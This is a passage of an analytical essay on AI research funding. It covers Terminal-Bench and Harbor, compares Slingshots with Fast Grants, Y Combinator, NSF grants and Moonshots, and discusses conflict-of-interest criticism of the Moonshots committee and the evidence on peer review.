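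Maintenance also needs continuing support, some of it from companies whose models the benchmark ranks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the sponsors of version 3.0. The Laude Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped fund the leaderboard tests for version 4.0. Z.ai's work also contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1. AI companies are well placed to find faults because they run the benchmark often, but they have more reason to report the faults that lower their own scores. Outsiders can check for this bias in the public record of changes.

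### Harbor and Terminal-Bench-Science

Developers soon used the first version in ways the team had not planned. Some wrote their own tasks to test new versions of their agents before release. One person generated similar tasks to train a model with reinforcement learning, and the GEPA team connected Terminal-Bench to its method for rewriting prompts. All of them needed software that could run an agent in a container, record what it did and return a score.

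Harbor, which the team released alongside version 2.0, does this for any set of tasks in the right format. It can also spread the work across thousands of containers hosted by cloud computing companies. Running many tasks at once with the original software required a very large machine, which might handle 32 containers.

By March 2026, the team had adapted dozens of benchmarks to Harbor, and outsiders were using it for projects such as RuneBench, in which agents play the online game RuneScape. AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* guide covers its use in another collection of AI tests. Google's Android Bench is the most telling example, because Google replaced a system it already had. According to Android Developers, Google first released the benchmark in March 2026 and moved it to Harbor in July. Harbor may well outlast every set of Terminal-Bench tasks, because new benchmarks can use it after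 the old ones are saturated.

Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led project, applies the same approach to scientific research. Its tasks come from researchers' own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Of 920 proposals, reviewers approved 464, contributors submitted 386 as working tasks, and 70 made it into the first release, which Steven Dillmann announced in August 2026.

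The best model at release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, has since reached 68.1%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. The scientists had calibrated the tasks to be hard for the strongest models of the summer, but that difficulty largely disappeared with the next generation. The scientists were already collecting tasks for a second release, with a deadline of October 5.

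The project thanks the Laude Institute for support through Slingshots, but it also had a grant from Snorkel AI and free use of models from several AI companies. Hancock, Konwinski and Shaw are among its advisors.

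## How it compares with Fast Grants, accelerators and panel review

### Fast Grants

Fast Grants is the best-known recent attempt to speed up research funding. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, the economist Tyler Cowen and the Berkeley bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many scientists wanted to work on the virus but were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants. According to Fortune (2023), the idea came out of a five-minute phone call in March 2020. Cowen's employer, George Mason University, hosted the program, and Collison and other technology businesspeople funded it.

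Fast Grants offered $10,000 to $500,000 and a decision in under 48 hours, according to the call for applications reproduced in the University of Arizona's *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. The University of Guelph told its researchers that the form should take less than 30 minutes. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reported that recipients could spend the money as they chose. In return, they sent brief updates, which could be a one-paragraph email, and posted a public draft of any paper when they submitted it to a journal. The university could keep no more than 10% of the grant for overhead.

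Fast Grants kept panel review but cut the paperwork and the wait. A team of 20 anonymous biomedical scientists reviewed the applications, according to the *Fast Grants* page of the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program that backed a second round. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that later rounds took up to two weeks and that more than 260 investigators received funding. Fast Grants gave away more than $50 million in all. By comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* describes a yearly funding cycle at the NIH, the main US funder of medical research.

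In 2021 Fast Grants' founders published a retrospective that included a survey of recipients. Cowen posted extracts on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by "a few months." On research funding in general, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.

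The survey had no control group of similar scientists who did not get a grant. Recipients knew whether their labs were short of money, but they had to guess whether another funder would have supported them a few months later, and they were answering the people who had funded them. The survey is good evidence that recipients needed and valued the grants, but it can't show how much research the program added. Fast Grants stopped taking applications at one point because it had so many qualified ones. Following up with the applicants it narrowly rejected would have provided a useful comparison, showing how many found money elsewhere and how much later.

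Some individual cases in which an obvious alternative funder had failed to act are more persuasive than the percentages. Yale had an endowment of over $30 billion, but its School of Public Health did not provide timely funding for SalivaDirect, a successful spit test developed at the university. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the NIH had not funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals.

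The pandemic also made the case for speed unusually strong. Few AI projects are that urgent, but delay can still hurt them. The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science more than doubled within weeks of the benchmark's release, when a new generation of models arrived. A team that waits six months for money to build a benchmark may find that new models can already do the tasks it planned.

### Terms side by side

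The table compares Slingshots with four other ways to fund technical work. Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, gives young companies money and close help for a fixed period. The terms shown are from the standard deal it introduced in 2022. The National Science Foundation (NSF) amount is the limit for a small project in its core computer science programs in the early 2020s. Moonshots is the Laude Institute's competition for larger grants.

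| Program | Application | Time to decision | Amount | Help beyond money | Obligation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshots | Short online form and an uploaded document | Not published | Not published | Engineers, compute, advice, introductions | Release the work as open source | Not published |
| Fast Grants | Online form, under 30 minutes | 48 hours at first, later up to two weeks | $10,000 to $500,000 | None advertised | Brief updates, public drafts of papers | Program leaders, with 20 scientists as reviewers |
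| Y Combinator | Online form, short video, interview | Usually weeks | $500,000 | About three months of advice, introductions to investors | 7% of the company, plus more shares later | Its partners |
| Ordinary NSF grant | Up to 15 pages, plus a budget and other documents | About six months | Up to $600,000 over three years | Usually none | Regular reports, public access to papers | NSF staff, advised by outside reviewers |
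| Moonshots | Abstract, then a four-page proposal | Almost five months after the deadline | $100,000 to $250,000, then a chance at $10 million | A chance to pitch to other funders | For the eight winners, four products in six months | A committee of 27 |

Fast Grants assumed that scientists knew what to do and had the people to do it, so it gave them money and mostly left them alone. Slingshots is for researchers who may also lack an engineer, computing power or a sense of what users want. Providing engineers is harder to expand than a grant budget, because each one can only join so many teams at once. Hands-on help also gives the funder more influence over the work. Konwinski's advice to release Terminal-Bench with fewer tasks seems to have been good, but 78% of the Fast Grants respondents were already unhappy with how much their funding shaped their research. A scientist with a clear plan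 and a trained team might well prefer to receive only money.

Like Slingshots, Y Combinator gives close, practical help, but it takes equity in the companies it funds. No Slingshots announcement mentions equity. Y Combinator pays $125,000 for 7% of a company, valuing it at about $1.8 million. It invests another $375,000 that converts to shares later, on the best terms the company gives other early investors.

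An accelerator makes its money from the few companies that become very valuable, so it has little reason to support a benchmark that will never earn anything. Slingshots can support that kind of project. But an accelerator eventually learns from the market whether it chose well, while a funder that takes no equity needs another way to find out, such as tracking whether people still use a project two years after the grant.

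Slingshots both funds research and helps move it into use, two jobs that the NSF largely separates. The agency's acting head writes in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that its discovery programs will fund basic research "without the need to address later-stage development." Other NSF programs deal with the barriers between a discovery and its use. A researcher with an NSF discovery grant can therefore stop after publishing a paper, whereas a Slingshots recipient has to release something.

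### Moonshots

The institute also runs a program much closer to ordinary panel review. According to the Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026), it called for proposals on June 18, 2025, and named its selection committee on October 8. It accepted abstracts until October 25 and final applications until November 25, then announced the winners on April 15, 2026. Applicants had the first five of those ten months to form teams and write. The committee took a little under five months to choose the winners, which is similar to the NSF's review time.

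Moonshots is also more restrictive about who can lead a team. The call for proposals on the Laude Institute's *Moonshots* page required each team's leader to be a permanent computer science professor in the United States or Canada, so the PhD students who lead SREGym, a Slingshots benchmark, would not have qualified. Each of the eight winning teams had six months to produce a vision paper, a benchmark with a prize, an open-source proof of concept and a proposal for a research lab costing at least $10 million.

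Those eight teams received $250,000 each. The institute then added four runners-up at $200,000 and 13 honorable mentions at $100,000, so it funded 25 of 125 proposals, or one in five. (Its timeline counts 120 final applications. The other five may have stopped at the abstract.)

Konwinski wrote on the Laude Institute's page about the winners that some proposals "would not have existed without this call," based on what the proposers told him. Like the Fast Grants survey, this evidence relies on researchers' own accounts of what they would have done otherwise. It also concerns only the proposals, and many of those researchers might have spent the time on other good work.

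### The committee members who won

Bak-Coleman objected in November 2026 that members of the Moonshots committee were allowed to win. He set aside the members he thought unlikely to apply, such as emeritus professors and technology executives. Of the 13 academics left, eight were on funded teams, including James Zou of Stanford, who was on two.

The institute's list of the top eight teams confirms five of the names: Zou, Michiel Bakker, Erik Brynjolfsson, David Rand and Diyi Yang. Brynjolfsson and Yang were on the same team, so four of the eight top awards went to teams with a committee member, including both awards in the civic discourse category.

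The figure of 13 depends on Bak-Coleman's judgment about who was likely to apply. He lists 16 academics on the committee, and including all of them lowers the share from 62% to 50%, still far above the one in five proposals that won something. Some of the gap is expected, because the institute chose prominent researchers for the committee, who would probably have done better than average in any fair contest. Some members may also have joined several proposals. Outsiders can't work out how much of an advantage committee members had, if any, without knowing how many of their proposals lost.

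The institute does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest rule for Moonshots or publicly answered Bak-Coleman. According to its timeline, it used the abstracts to "finalize review assignments," so each member may have read only some of the proposals and none of their own.

Other organizations have written rules for reviewers' conflicts of interest. Arizona State University's *Guide for Designing and Managing External Solicitations with COI Safeguards* (2025) recommends that reviewers sign disclosures before they receive any proposals and stay out of both scoring and discussion when they have a conflict. It also recommends that staff record who stepped aside and why. Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets, is stricter. Its *COI Policy* (2024) bars steering committee members from applying while they serve. Under that rule, the eight academics would have had to choose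 between judging and competing.

Banning committee members from applying has a drawback in a small field, because the best judges of a proposal are often the people most likely to write a good one. But Moonshots had 27 committee members and could have lost eight without running short of expertise. Recusal alone protects less, because the remaining members still know they are judging a colleague's proposal.

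The missing rule matters more now that $17.25 million of NSF money gives taxpayers a stake in how the committee chooses. Bak-Coleman's wider point about the money is less convincing. His estimate of around $44 million across both rounds seems to assume four labs at $10 million each, but the institute has promised only one and hoped for as many as four. He also says the program "nearly outspends" a $95 million NSF total, apparently for the social sciences, but $44 million is less than half of that.

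He also worries about what he calls industrial selection, in which companies influence a field by funding the researchers and topics that already suit them, without corrupting anyone. His example is a sugar company that pays for honest studies of exercise and obesity. He sees something similar in the Moonshots category on retraining workers, which he thinks assumes that AI will replace them.

Some of these criticisms of Moonshots also apply to Slingshots, which has no published recusal rule and has funded 15 projects with ties to the institute. But nobody can repeat Bak-Coleman's count for Slingshots without knowing who makes the final choice. Moonshots was easier to criticize partly because it published more. The complaint about public money does not apply to Slingshots, since the NSF award is for Moonshots. The complaint about topics is weaker because Slingshots does not set topics, although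 whoever picks the projects can still favor some kinds of work.

### Does a slower decision choose better projects?

Fast decisions are worthwhile only if a slower review would not choose much better projects. The best-known evidence comes from the NIH, where panels of scientists score each proposal. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents.

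A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed those data in the journal *eLife*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because by then the NIH was rejecting most proposals below that level. Within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

The two findings are compatible. Panels can probably tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one, but they are much worse at ranking the strong ones, and a funder that can fund only one proposal in ten spends most of its effort on that ranking. This gives some indirect support to a quick review that removes the weak applications and spends little time ranking the rest. Both studies measured success largely by citations, covered medical research, and could not follow the proposals that the NIH turned down. Neither compared a two-day review with a six-month one.

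An older NSF program, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, let the agency's staff make small awards quickly, without the usual outside review. One in ten of the awards studied led to transformative results under a strict definition, according to the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding. Judging that rate requires a matching figure for ordinary NSF grants. Even then, the comparison could be skewed, because staff may have saved the program for unusually adventurous ideas. Staff also used the program less than they could have. In 2009 the NSF's director urged them to spend up to 5% of their budgets on its two successors, but they never came close to that share.

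*New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) argues that it is not yet possible to judge most proposed reforms, because funders run few experiments and have no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. An institute could help by running an experiment itself, for example by choosing at random among the applications its reviewers found equally good and then following the funded and unfunded groups.

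The benefit of a short application is much easier to see. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Laude Institute's methods, gives the example of a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, which together takes more research time than the fellowship funds. Moonshots proposals were only four pages, but if each of the program's 600 researchers spent just a week on an application, that was about 12 years of work. The Slingshots form requires far less, and this may be a bigger advantage than a quick decision.

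### Does requiring a release leave out good research?

Patterson, the institute's board chair, argues for research that produces something people can use. In his message about the Moonshots winners, he attributed the success of his best labs to small teams, hard deadlines and a duty to build something that worked. Those labs produced RISC, a simpler way to design processors, and RAID, a way to store data reliably across several disks. He traces more than $1 trillion in economic value to $100 million of public investment in his labs.

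Even if that figure is right, it comes from one exceptionally successful researcher looking back at his own projects. Other labs with the same rules may have produced little, and his examples don't isolate the effect of building something from that of good people or a deadline. They do show that the approach can work very well in computer systems, where a design is hard to evaluate until someone builds it.

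Theory is a worse fit. A proof that no training method of a certain kind can prevent a certain failure could save other researchers years, but it isn't something they can install. Its author could perhaps satisfy the rule by publishing the proof openly, but would have trouble saying what would help "ship" the research, as the application form asks. None of the 42 Slingshots appears to be mainly theoretical, which may be because theorists did not apply or because they need less of what the program offers. A small funder can reasonably specialize in software and data as long as others pay for theory, but the same requirement would do real damage if a major public funder adopted it.

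Negative results are a more practical problem. Some fit the rule well. Buchanan and colleagues, for example, found faults in 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the result was a repaired benchmark that anyone could use. But if a team promises a tool and discovers after three months that the idea behind it does not work, the most useful thing it could release is a clear account of the failure, with the code and data. Because it promised a tool and hopes for another grant, the team may be tempted to release a mediocre one instead. The institute could reduce that temptation by stating that a documented failure counts as a release.
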